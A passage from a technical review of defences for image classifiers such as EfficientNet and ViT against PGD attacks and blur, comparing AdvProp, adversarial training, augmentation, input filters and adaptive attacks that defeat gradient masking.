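| Statistics only | Clean | 94.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Statistics only | Attacked | 81.9% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| Scales and shifts only | Clean | 89.2% | 49.5% | 43.0% |
| Scales and shifts only | Attacked | 85.5% | 49.4% | 43.0% |

Separate scales and shifts alone reproduce nearly the whole effect of two batch norms. Separate statistics also help at this budget, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.0% to 43.0%, but they gave at most 10.6% at 16/255.

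Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's comparison of the stored statistics. Each set was collected with the network using different scales and shifts, which change the values that later layers receive. When the scales and shifts were the same, clean and attacked images had similar statistics, and random noise of the same size changed the statistics about as much as an attack did. They conclude that the network has two tasks, classifying clean images and withstanding attacks, and needs a few separate parameters for each.

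This explanation fits the evidence better than a mismatch in statistics, although neither study repeated the tests on an EfficientNet. Under this explanation, the 3.4-point and 1.9-point losses on B0 and B7 show how differently the two complete sets of layers behave, and may be weak evidence of how much clean and attacked images differ.

### Does AdvProp defend against PGD?

In Taori and colleagues' testbed, AdvProp raises accuracy, averaged over four mild PGD attacks, from 30.7% to 44.3% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 34.3% to 50.7% for B6. The testbed has no figures for B7.

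These averages show that AdvProp helps against very small perturbations, but, like those of the standard models, they are compatible with complete failure under the strongest attack, at 2/255. B6, with 84.8% clean accuracy, would still average 50.7% if it scored zero under that attack and 67.6% under each of the other three.

A ResNet-50 from the same testbed, adversarially trained at 4/255, averages about 60% under the four attacks, about two points below its clean accuracy of 62.4%, while B6 with AdvProp loses 34 points. Another ResNet-50 from the testbed, trained on images with random Gaussian noise but not on adversarial examples, averages 43.9%, almost the same as B0 with AdvProp.

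The design of AdvProp also gives little reason to expect robustness. The finished model uses the main batch norm, whose scales and shifts were learned only from clean images. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a network trained with two batch norms and evaluated with the main one had 94.9% accuracy on clean images but 0.1% under AutoAttack.

Rebuffi and colleagues found the same on ImageNet with the transformer ViT-B/16. They gave clean and attacked images separate scales and shifts in every normalisation layer, so this is the closest equivalent to AdvProp in their study. With the scales and shifts for clean images, the model scored 83.6% on unaltered images and zero under 40-step PGD at 4/255. An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp would probably also score close to zero at that budget, though its different architecture might retain slightly more accuracy.

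With the other set of parameters, which was trained on attacked images, the same transformer had 77.7% clean accuracy and 50.0% robust accuracy. The network could therefore be robust, but only with those parameters. An EfficientNet's auxiliary batch norm, which AdvProp discards, might work the same way. With it, B7 has 83.3% clean accuracy, only 1.2 points below the standard model. Xie and colleagues don't report B7's accuracy under attack with the auxiliary batch norm. It may be modest, because AdvProp trains against attacks aimed at a random wrong label, which are easier to withstand than ordinary PGD, where any wrong label counts as a success.

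A network that kept both batch norms would have to use the right one for each test image. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that test images aren't labeled as clean or attacked. A detector could make the choice, but an adaptive attacker would then try to fool the detector as well.

### Making AdvProp cheaper

AdvProp trains on both the clean image and the attacked one, so it needs K + 2 passes for K attack steps, one more than training only on attacked images. With five steps, it takes about seven times as much computation as standard training. The EfficientNet comparisons above don't correct for this, so they don't show whether AdvProp is the best use of the extra computation.

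*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on ResNet-50 using the same amount of compute for each. Its ImageNet-C scores are on a different scale from the mCEs above, but lower is still better.

| Training | Relative cost | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one step | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3 |
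| AdvProp, five steps, 15 epochs instead of 105 | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4 |

Fast AdvProp generates adversarial examples for only a fifth of the images, using a single attack step, and uses the same pass to update the weights, as "free" adversarial training does. It also trains for 87 epochs instead of 105, which cancels the remaining extra computation.

Reusing that pass unexpectedly raised accuracy on attacked training images to 88.0%, higher than the 73.3% on clean ones. Batch normalisation was leaking information between images that the network had processed together during both the attack and training. Shuffling the attacked images between processors before training on them fixed the problem.

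Fast AdvProp raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and not at all for ResNet-101. It improved ImageNet-C scores by 2.1 points for ResNet-50, 3.0 for ResNet-101 and 2.5 for ResNet-152. Such similar gains across three ResNets are weak evidence for Mei and colleagues' claim that the method scales better with larger networks.

### Transformers and switchable networks

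Pyramid adversarial training, by Herrmann and others, applied the idea to transformers. It builds each perturbation from several layers, ranging from single pixels to large blocks, and lets the coarser layers change the image more. In Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison, it raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy from 82.6% to 83.1% and its ImageNet-C accuracy from 64.5% to 67.0%, without using separate parameters for attacked images.

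A vision transformer processes a learned vector, called the classification token, along with the image patches. In their own method, Rebuffi and colleagues trained one token on clean images and another on attacked ones, and shared all other parameters. This adds just 768 parameters to a network with 86 million. Swapping the token switches the network between a clean mode and a robust mode.

| ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD at 4/255 |
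|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.6% | 0.0% |
| Training only on attacked images | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Two tokens, clean mode | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| Two tokens, robust mode | 77.7% | 49.9% |

The clean mode beats a network trained the standard way by 0.9 points. The robust mode is 0.8 points more accurate on clean images than a network trained only on attacked ones, but 6.3 points less robust. Giving the attacked images 60% of the weight in the loss, instead of half, raised the clean mode's clean accuracy to 83.8% and the robust mode's robust accuracy to 52.2%.

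When Rebuffi and colleagues trained with a one-step attack, as Fast AdvProp does, the robust mode had no robustness and the clean mode's accuracy fell to about 81%, below that of standard training. They suspect catastrophic overfitting.

The two tokens can also be blended, with weight β on the clean token and 1 − β on the other. Lowering β from 1 to 0 gradually reduces clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. Blending two separately trained networks in the same way severely reduced both. A blend with β = 0.9 had the highest average accuracy over eight variants of ImageNet, and reached 70.1% on ImageNet-C.

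Whoever runs such a network still has to choose a mode without knowing which images an attacker has altered. In the table, the robust mode is 5.9 points less accurate than the other mode on clean images but 49.9 points more accurate on attacked ones. By the break-even formula used earlier for adversarial training, the robust mode gives better overall accuracy when more than 5.9 / (5.9 + 49.9) = 10.6% of the images are attacked.

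## Does protection against PGD also protect against blur, and the reverse?

Protection against PGD doesn't reliably protect against blur, or the reverse. Adversarial training makes networks depend less on fine detail, which should help when blur removes it. But it also lowers clean accuracy, and most adversarially trained networks are less accurate on corrupted images than ordinary ones. Training on blurred or otherwise altered images usually raises accuracy on corrupted images, but leaves networks almost defenceless against PGD at the usual perturbation budgets.

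### Less dependence on fine detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added faint waves of one spatial frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the errors. A normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random Gaussian noise both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies.

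Both methods improved accuracy on noisy images and on many blurred ones, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. Fog adds a smooth haze, so it mostly changes the low frequencies. Lowering the contrast weakens every frequency, including the low ones these networks now depend on.

The same shift towards low frequencies occurs on ImageNet. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 14 networks, none of them EfficientNets. They removed the high frequencies from each image, then gradually restored them until the network classified it correctly. Adversarial training lowered the average cut-off frequency needed in all 14 networks. The cut-off fell from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50, and from 28.1 to 22.5 for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network.

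Gaussian blur also removes high frequencies, though more gradually than this filter. Adversarially trained networks should therefore keep a larger share of their correct answers under blur than normally trained networks do. Whether they also classify a larger number of blurred images correctly depends on how much adversarial training lowered their clean accuracy.

In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean images and 41.9% of Gaussian-blurred ones correctly, so it kept 55% of its clean accuracy under blur. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 66.1% clean accuracy, so it would have to keep 63% of that (41.9 / 66.1) to match the ordinary model on blurred images. The frequency test makes some improvement over 55% likely, but it doesn't show whether the improvement would reach 63%.

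### Most networks still lose accuracy on corrupted images

ARES-Bench tests 55 ImageNet models for robustness to attack and for what Liu and colleagues call natural robustness, meaning accuracy on new photographs, drawings and corrupted images. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of seven networks. Adversarial training used three-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, and AutoAttack was run with the same budget on 1,000 images. A lower mCE is better. Swin and ViT are both transformers.

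| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, adversarial | mCE, standard | mCE, adversarial | AutoAttack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 76.7 | 84.7 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.3 | 75.6 | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 49.5 | 63.5 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 44.6 | 59.3 | 60.1% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 54.4 | 60.7 | 57.3% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | 68.0 | 72.2 | 43.7% |
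| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 65.7 | 63.4 | 49.7% |

Adversarial training raised the mCE of every network in the table except ViT-B. The largest increase was 14.7 points, for ConvNeXt-L. Because mCE is an average over fifteen corruptions, robustness to blur could have fallen by less, or even improved.

Much of the damage seems to come from lower clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-152's clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's, but its mCE is slightly better. As Taori and colleagues found on video frames, adversarial training can raise effective robustness while lowering relative robustness. Someone choosing a model for blurred photographs would care more about relative robustness.

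Liu and colleagues describe ViT as the exception to the trade-off, because adversarial training raised its average accuracy over their ten natural test sets. On corrupted images, adversarial training raised the accuracy of ViT-B but not of ViT-S. They suggest that attacked images act as extra augmentation, which ViT needs because its design has fewer built-in assumptions about images than that of a convolutional network.

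A weak baseline may also have helped. Their ordinary ViT-B has 75.8% clean accuracy, while Rebuffi and colleagues reached 82.6% with standard training of a ViT-B/16. A better-trained ViT would have had more accuracy to lose.

The adversarially trained networks improved on some images with altered texture, but using coarser features evidently didn't prepare them for every kind of change. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 13.2% on photographs repainted in other styles, and from 35.4% to 40.3% on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. It fell from 17.9% to 9.1% on everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

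### A smaller budget changes the result

The trade-off depends on the perturbation budget used in training, so Liu and colleagues go too far in calling it inherent to a given architecture. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, showed that adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images if the budget suits that purpose. They also found that it worked better than training with Gaussian noise of a fixed strength, because networks tend to overfit to that strength.

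A small budget probably works because it discourages only the most fragile features, so networks can still use most of the fine detail that helps on clean images. A budget large enough for PGD robustness makes them use less of that detail.

A model designed to withstand corruptions can have almost no protection against stronger attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested one such CIFAR-10 model, by Kireev and others. It had 94.75% clean accuracy but only 0.16% robust accuracy under an L∞ attack.

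ARES-Bench also includes a ResNet-152 that another group trained with a budget of 16/255. Compared with the ResNet-152 trained at 4/255, it had a worse mCE (82.5 against 75.6), and its clean accuracy was seven points lower. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was also lower at 4/255 (41.0% against 46.7%), but higher at 8/255. This network had extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals, so the budget may not explain the whole difference.

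AdvProp likewise improves EfficientNets' accuracy on corrupted images but probably fails under PGD at 4/255. Both methods train on attacked images for benefits other than resistance to strong attacks.

### What ordinary augmentation does

Taori and colleagues' results showed that AutoAugment helps EfficientNets on corrupted images but not under mild PGD. Yin and colleagues found AutoAugment very effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images too, and suggest that varied alterations avoid the low-frequency weakness caused by training with noise alone. RandAugment and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, also improve results on corruptions. But none of these methods trains a network on the small, coordinated pixel changes that PGD finds.

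Augmentation can be useful against PGD when combined with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained Swin-S on attacked images and added one technique at a time:

| Training of Swin-S | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| With RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| With RandAugment and Mixup | 76.4% | 54.9% |

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. It contributed far more than RandAugment, whose one-point gain is too small to be sure of on 1,000 test images. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, which is severe in adversarial training. The same explanation fits the benefit Yang and colleagues got from dropout.

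Augmentation and adversarial training don't always combine well. In OODRobustBench, one robust CIFAR-10 model lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the test images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points. Some adversarially trained models that used AutoAugment had a milder form of the same problem.

### Training on blurred images

The most direct protection against blur is to train on blurred images. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, using a ViT-B/16 rather than an EfficientNet. They fine-tuned the network on 10,000 ImageNet images blurred with a Gaussian filter, then tested it on 1,000 new blurred images. They call this adversarial training, although no attacker chose the alterations.

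| Blur used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on blurred images |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| σ = 1 | 72.5% |
| σ = 2 | 74.4% |
| σ = 4 | 75.3% |

The strongest blur removed about 30% of the errors. The difference between the σ = 2 and σ = 4 networks is within the uncertainty of a 1,000-image test, but both clearly did better than the original. This protection hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

Fine-tuning on blur also hardly changed accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, and networks fine-tuned on noise gained almost nothing on blurred images. Blur removes high frequencies and noise adds them, so learning to manage without fine detail is evidently different from learning to ignore false detail. PGD also adds a faint pattern, so training on blur is unlikely to protect against it, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

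They also found that, after fine-tuning, the correct class became the leading candidate at an earlier layer when the image was blurred. But near the end of the network, the internal features of a sharp image and its blurred copy were only about as similar as before. The network seems to have learned to make better use of the information left in blurred images, without forming new features that blur doesn't affect.

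An EfficientNet might respond differently, because fine-tuning on blur could also change its stored batch-norm statistics. A network fine-tuned only on blurred images might then lose accuracy on sharp ones. Fine-tuning on a mix of sharp and blurred images would reduce that risk.

### Noisy Student

The largest gains on corrupted images for EfficientNets came from extra data combined with augmentation. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*:

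1. Train an EfficientNet, the teacher, on ImageNet.
2. Use it to label 300 million other images.
3. Train a student that is as large or larger on both sets of images, with RandAugment, dropout and randomly skipped layers.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The teacher labels unaltered images, and the student is trained to reproduce those labels from altered versions. The largest student, EfficientNet-L2, reached 88.4% clean accuracy and an mCE of 28.3, compared with an mCE of 45.7 for the best earlier model cited. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alterations, because the student was also trained on far more images.

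The method also improved accuracy under FGSM, although training used no attacked images. But under ten steps of PGD at 16/255, accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 4.4%. A network can therefore become much better on corrupted images and still fail on more than 95% of strongly attacked ones. The result doesn't show how EfficientNet-L2 would do at 4/255, because the budget was four times the usual one for ImageNet and the network took 800×800 images, which may make an attack easier.

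In ARES-Bench, pre-training on more labelled data also improved robustness to corruption without consistently improving robustness to attack. ImageNet21k pre-training lowered mean corruption error (mCE) from 54.4 to 43.6 for Swin-B and from 65.7 to 42.5 for ViT-B. It made ViT more robust to AutoAttack but Swin less robust. Pre-training ViT to fill in hidden parts of images also improved results on corrupted images but lowered robustness to attack, especially at large perturbation budgets.

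### When an image is both corrupted and attacked

Attackers will sometimes start from a photograph that is already blurred or foggy. OODRobustBench tests 706 models, most of them adversarially trained, by attacking images that have already been changed in some other way. For ImageNet, these images come from four collections of new or unusual photographs and artwork and from the fifteen standard ImageNet-C corruptions.

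Its headline figure for ImageNet is an average fall in robustness of 24 percentage points, given as "24%". This figure combines two tests. Robust accuracy falls by 27 points when the images change but the type of attack stays the same, and by 22 points when the images stay the same but the attack is of a kind not used in training. The 27-point fall is therefore more relevant here.

Even that number is a poor measure of robustness to blur alone. Half of the benchmark's score comes from the new photographs and artwork and the other half from the corruptions, so ImageNet-C's four standard blurs contribute only about 13%.

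The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models. "Changed" images are again an equal mix of new photographs and corruptions.

| Model | Clean | Changed | Clean and attacked | Changed and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for corruptions, by Kireev and others | 94.8% | 80.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Trained for corruptions, by another group | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Most robust to attack | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 44.5% |
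| Second most robust | 95.2% | 79.1% | 69.5% | 43.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.7% | 31.7% |

The second most robust model comes within 1.3 points of Kireev et al.'s model on corrupted images and keeps 69.5% accuracy under attack. So, at least on CIFAR-10, a model can be robust to attack without doing poorly on corrupted images. TRADES, an older method, does much worse on both measures.

Changed images still reduce robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. On these images, the most robust model loses 17 percentage points without an attack (18% of its original accuracy) and 26 points with one (37% of its original accuracy under attack).

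For corruptions alone, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the CIFAR-10 results:

robust accuracy on corrupted images ≈ 0.79 · (robust accuracy on clean images) − 4.2

A model with 50% robust accuracy on clean images would be expected to keep about 35% on corrupted images, and one with 70% would be expected to keep about 51%. Models that are more robust on clean images are therefore expected to be more robust on corrupted ones too, but the gap between the two accuracies grows from 15 to 19 points. The fitted line matched the results closely for all four blurs, with an R² between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 would mean every model lay exactly on the line.

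For ImageNet, extending the trend line for changed images to the best possible model predicts only 43% robust accuracy. This prediction applies to existing training methods. A new method could break the pattern, as a few of the best models already do for noise, fog and contrast.

### Fine-tuning and the choice of network

Many users start from a network trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own images. Even ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no attacked images, affects the two kinds of robustness differently. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Base this way on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps, while accuracy under PGD at 1/255 peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%.

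By contrast, accuracy on a different style of image, such as sketches after training on photographs, rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that late fine-tuning adds features that are predictive but easy to attack, consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account. They did not test blur. Stopping fine-tuning early would preserve some resistance to very weak attacks, but 25% at 1/255 is too little to serve as a defence.

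*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares ways of fine-tuning on attacked images. It covers 40 pre-trained networks, each with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, on six small datasets. Training used a perturbation budget of 4/255. The tests used clean images, AutoAttack with three kinds of budget, and a mixture of common corruptions that included defocus, motion and zoom blur.

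ConvNeXt-B with TRADES ranked first of 80 combinations, averaging 66% accuracy over all datasets and tests. EfficientNet-B0 ranked 78th with adversarial training (13%) and last with TRADES (12%). Across all the combinations, clean accuracy correlated more strongly with accuracy on common corruptions than with accuracy under any of the attacks.

B0's small size can't explain its result, because MobileNetV3, a close relative of similar size, averaged 29%. Nor is B0 unable to learn from attacked images. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, adversarially trained four EfficientNets on ImageNet and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255:

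| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 61.8% | 35.1% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 64.0% | 37.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 64.8% | 38.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 67.7% | 41.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 69.5% | 41.0% |

B0 matches ResNet-50 under attack with about a fifth of the parameters. Its poor fine-tuning results are more likely due to the training settings or the small datasets. The researchers chose the settings within 140 minutes of computation per combination, and the largest dataset had fewer than 7,000 training images.

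Starting from an adversarially trained network helped most when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best such network ranked only ninth. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* did not include an adversarially trained EfficientNet as a starting point, so B0 never had this advantage.

### The defences side by side

An asterisk marks a cell without EfficientNet evidence. These cells give results from other architectures where available. The EfficientNet results in the last column are averages over many corruptions, and none is for Gaussian blur alone.

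| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD and related attacks | Blur and other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | Lower, by 1.9 points for L1 | 35% to 42% under AutoAttack for B0 to B3 | Usually worse* |
| Adversarial training with a budget chosen for corruptions | Close to standard* | Close to zero at usual budgets* | Better* |
| AdvProp | Higher for B5 to B7 | Better under mild attacks; probably close to zero at 4/255* | Better |
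| AutoAugment | Higher | Slightly worse under mild attacks | Better |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | About the same* | Unknown* | Better* |
| Fine-tuning on blurred images | About the same* | Unknown* | Better on blur, unchanged on noise* |
| Noisy Student | Higher | 4.4% at 16/255 for L2 | Much better |
| Pre-training on ImageNet21k | Higher | Better for ViT, worse for Swin* | Better* |

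## Can a trained EfficientNet be protected without retraining it?

A trained EfficientNet can be partly protected without retraining it. Filtering the input takes the least effort, but it lowers clean accuracy and does little against an attacker who knows about the filter. Recomputing the batch-norm statistics helps with some kinds of blur, but barely with Gaussian blur. Combining the network with a second, adversarially trained classifier looks more promising against PGD, but requires training the second classifier.

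### What an input filter does

An input filter alters every image before it reaches the classifier, aiming to destroy the attacker's changes while keeping the object recognisable. Common filters include Gaussian blur, JPEG compression (which discards fine detail), and median filtering, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer brightness levels.

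Rounding pixel values from 8 bits to 4 removes some small perturbations but enlarges others. Only 16 values remain, spaced 17 apart. A pixel with the value 120 becomes 119, and so does one that an attacker has raised from 120 to 124. But a pixel with the value 126 also becomes 119, while one raised from 126 to 130 becomes 136, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 17. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 4 in 17 cross a boundary like this, and the average change is still 4. Rounding would therefore do almost nothing on average to weaken an attack on a linear classifier, which adds up many small aligned changes. A deep network might benefit more, because rounding also breaks up the perturbation's pattern.

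Blurring an image before classification weakens the fine patterns that attacks add, but it also removes fine detail that the network uses. This creates the distribution shift that a standard EfficientNet handles badly. The filter also adds to any blur already in the photograph. Two Gaussian blurs combine into one with σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so applying a σ = 2 filter to a photograph that already has a blur of σ = 2 gives σ ≈ 2.8.

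### A test on EfficientNet-B0

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested six filters on EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*. They used FGSM to attack 500 Tiny ImageNet images that all three networks had classified correctly. The table shows some of the results for B0 under the weakest attack.

| Filter | Clean images still correct | Attacked images recovered |
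|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 91.8% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 74.0% | 0.6% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 63.2% | 0.4% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 80.4% | 0.6% |
| Median, 5×5 pixels | 55.2% | 0.0% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 57.0% | 0.2% |

On EfficientNet-B0, no filter recovered more than 0.6% of the attacked images (three out of 500). Rounding to 4 bits recovered 52.2% on ResNet50, while no filter recovered more than 26.0% on MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference to depthwise-separable convolutions, which B0 and MobileNetV2 both use. They also write that nobody had tested such filters on networks of this kind, although *GraCIAS* (2020) had tested one on MobileNet.

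The results for attacked images may come from a fault in the experiment. The paper measures image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / typical pixel change)

For B0, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 4.56 dB at every ε. This corresponds to a typical change of about 151 brightness levels, or 59% of the full range, which is more than any small perturbation could cause. Mukta and colleagues attribute the constant value to the network's internal scaling and exclude B0 from their image-quality comparison, but they keep its recovery rates.

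Another possible explanation is that the attack erased the images. The study used the Keras library, whose EfficientNets expect pixel values from 0 to 255, but the paper describes images scaled to between −1 and 1. If the code clipped 0–255 images to that range after the attack, they would be almost black. The PSNR would then hardly depend on ε, the attack would nearly always succeed, and no filter could recover the images. All three effects match the B0 results, though only the code could confirm the cause.

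The attacks on the other two networks were not equally strong either. MobileNetV2's PSNR at ε = 0.1 is 26.28 dB, the same as ResNet50's at ε = 0.05, so the same ε seems to have changed ResNet50's pixels about twice as much. This can't explain why MobileNetV2 recovered less, since the attack on it was weaker, but it makes the comparison less reliable.

The attacks also look surprisingly strong. At the lowest ε, ResNet50 still classified only 5.8% of its images correctly, though the attack probably changed pixels by only about a quarter of a brightness level. Xie and colleagues measured 16.9% accuracy for a ResNet-50 under a one-step attack at 4/255, about 16 times that change.

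The clean-image results are more trustworthy because they don't depend on the attack, but they may not apply to ordinary photographs. Tiny ImageNet's pictures are only 64 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to 224, so they contain no real detail above about 0.14 cycles per pixel. A blur of σ = 1 leaves at least 67% of the amplitude of every pattern below that limit, yet B0 misclassified 26% of the blurred images. Sharper photographs would lose more detail to the same blur, but the classifier would also have more detail left to use.

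Mukta and colleagues argue that a filter could at least be used to detect attacks, by classifying each image with and without the filter and rejecting it if the two outputs differ by more than a set threshold. They did not test this. By their own account, filtering changes B0's outputs a lot on clean images and very little on attacked ones, so most of the images the rule rejected would be clean. Their recovery rates don't measure how much the outputs change, since a prediction can move from one wrong label to another.

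### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

FGSM is a weak attack, and Mukta and colleagues' attacker didn't know about the filters. Failure under those conditions would be bad news for a defence, but success would prove little. Many filters have looked effective only because the attack could not obtain useful gradients through them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes of such gradient masking and a way around each:

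- Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction to follow. The attacker can apply the real filter when computing the network's output but treat it as having a slope of 1 when computing the gradient. This works because the filtered image looks much like the original.
- A random filter gives a different gradient each time. The attacker can run the filter many times at each step and follow the average gradient.
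- A defence that repeats a calculation many times can make gradients vanish or become enormous. The attacker can rewrite the problem in different variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through those repetitions.

For a filter g and a classifier's loss L, the first of these methods uses the approximation

∇L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L evaluated at the filtered image g(x)

The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, but the errors matter less over many steps.

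Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, under the limits that each defence's developers had set. Guo and others had proposed filters that included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Their strongest filters had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet, but the new attacks reduced this to zero.

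A filter can leave an adversarially trained network less robust than it would be without one. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it appeared to give 80% robust accuracy against perturbations of about 8/255. A stronger attack lowered this to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had hampered the attack used in training, so the network had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

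Athalye and colleagues also list signs that gradients are masked:

- A one-step attack beats a repeated one.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing within the budget finds perturbations that PGD misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or an unlimited one fails to reach 100%.

None of these signs is conclusive, so a new defence also needs testing against an adaptive attack designed after the defence is complete. A single successful attack breaks a defence, so its developer has to argue that no attack within the budget would succeed.

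### Random transformations

Xie and others tried resizing each image to a random size and padding it with zeros at random positions, so that an attacker couldn't know which transformation the next image would receive. Under their strongest attack, the model still got 32.8% of the initially correct images right. An attack that averaged gradients over the random choices reduced this to zero with perturbations of about 8/255.

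Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that attacks can defeat most random defences without this averaging. Ordinary attacks with suitable step sizes defeated random resizing on every image, using 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. Over many steps, PGD samples enough random variations to average them out.

Stronger randomness hampers PGD but also makes the classifier worse. Gao and colleagues show why with a classifier that looks only at the sign of a single feature. The feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to the feature before classification. The figures below follow from their formulas if that number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the feature by 0.5.

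| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct examples that survive attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier refitted to the new data | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many random numbers | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

In this example, the defence lowers overall accuracy under attack because it causes many errors of its own. It appears to help if one counts only the images that were classified correctly before the attack. Refitting the classifier and taking a majority vote remove the added errors, but they also remove this apparent protection.

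Gao and colleagues found the same thing with a real network, a ResNet-34 that sorted photographs into ten categories. They defended it with BaRT, a method by Raff and others that applies several random transformations in a row, and used up to six. Without fine-tuning, the transformations reduced both clean accuracy and the success of the attack. Fine-tuning on transformed images restored clean accuracy to more than 90%, but the attack then succeeded almost every time at 8/255. Leaving the network unchanged therefore keeps some of the protection but leaves clean accuracy poor.

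Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, compared several defences on ImageNet at 4/255. These are their results for a ResNet-v2-50:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, unaware of the defence | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 45.0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| BaRT, five transformations | 50.8% | 23.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising | 67.8% | 65.4% | 36.4% | 40.9% |
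| DRIFT | 84.7% | 76.2% | 53.8% | 50.1% |

Guesmi and Shafique's own method, DRIFT, leaves the classifier unchanged and places four small learned filters in front of it. Training makes the gradients through these filters point in different directions, so an attacker who averages them gets less useful information. When they left out that part of the training, accuracy was almost unchanged under ordinary PGD, at 75.7%, but was only 3.7% under adaptive PGD.

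DRIFT's results need an independent test. The paper presents an attack that also treats the filters as having a slope of 1 as stronger, but accuracy under PGD rose to 60.2% when it was used. DRIFT's filters have usable gradients, so the substitution probably replaced exact gradients with worse ones. The lower figures in the table are better estimates, but they are still upper bounds on accuracy under attack. Guesmi and Shafique did not test an EfficientNet.

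### Dithering and diffusion on small and large transformers

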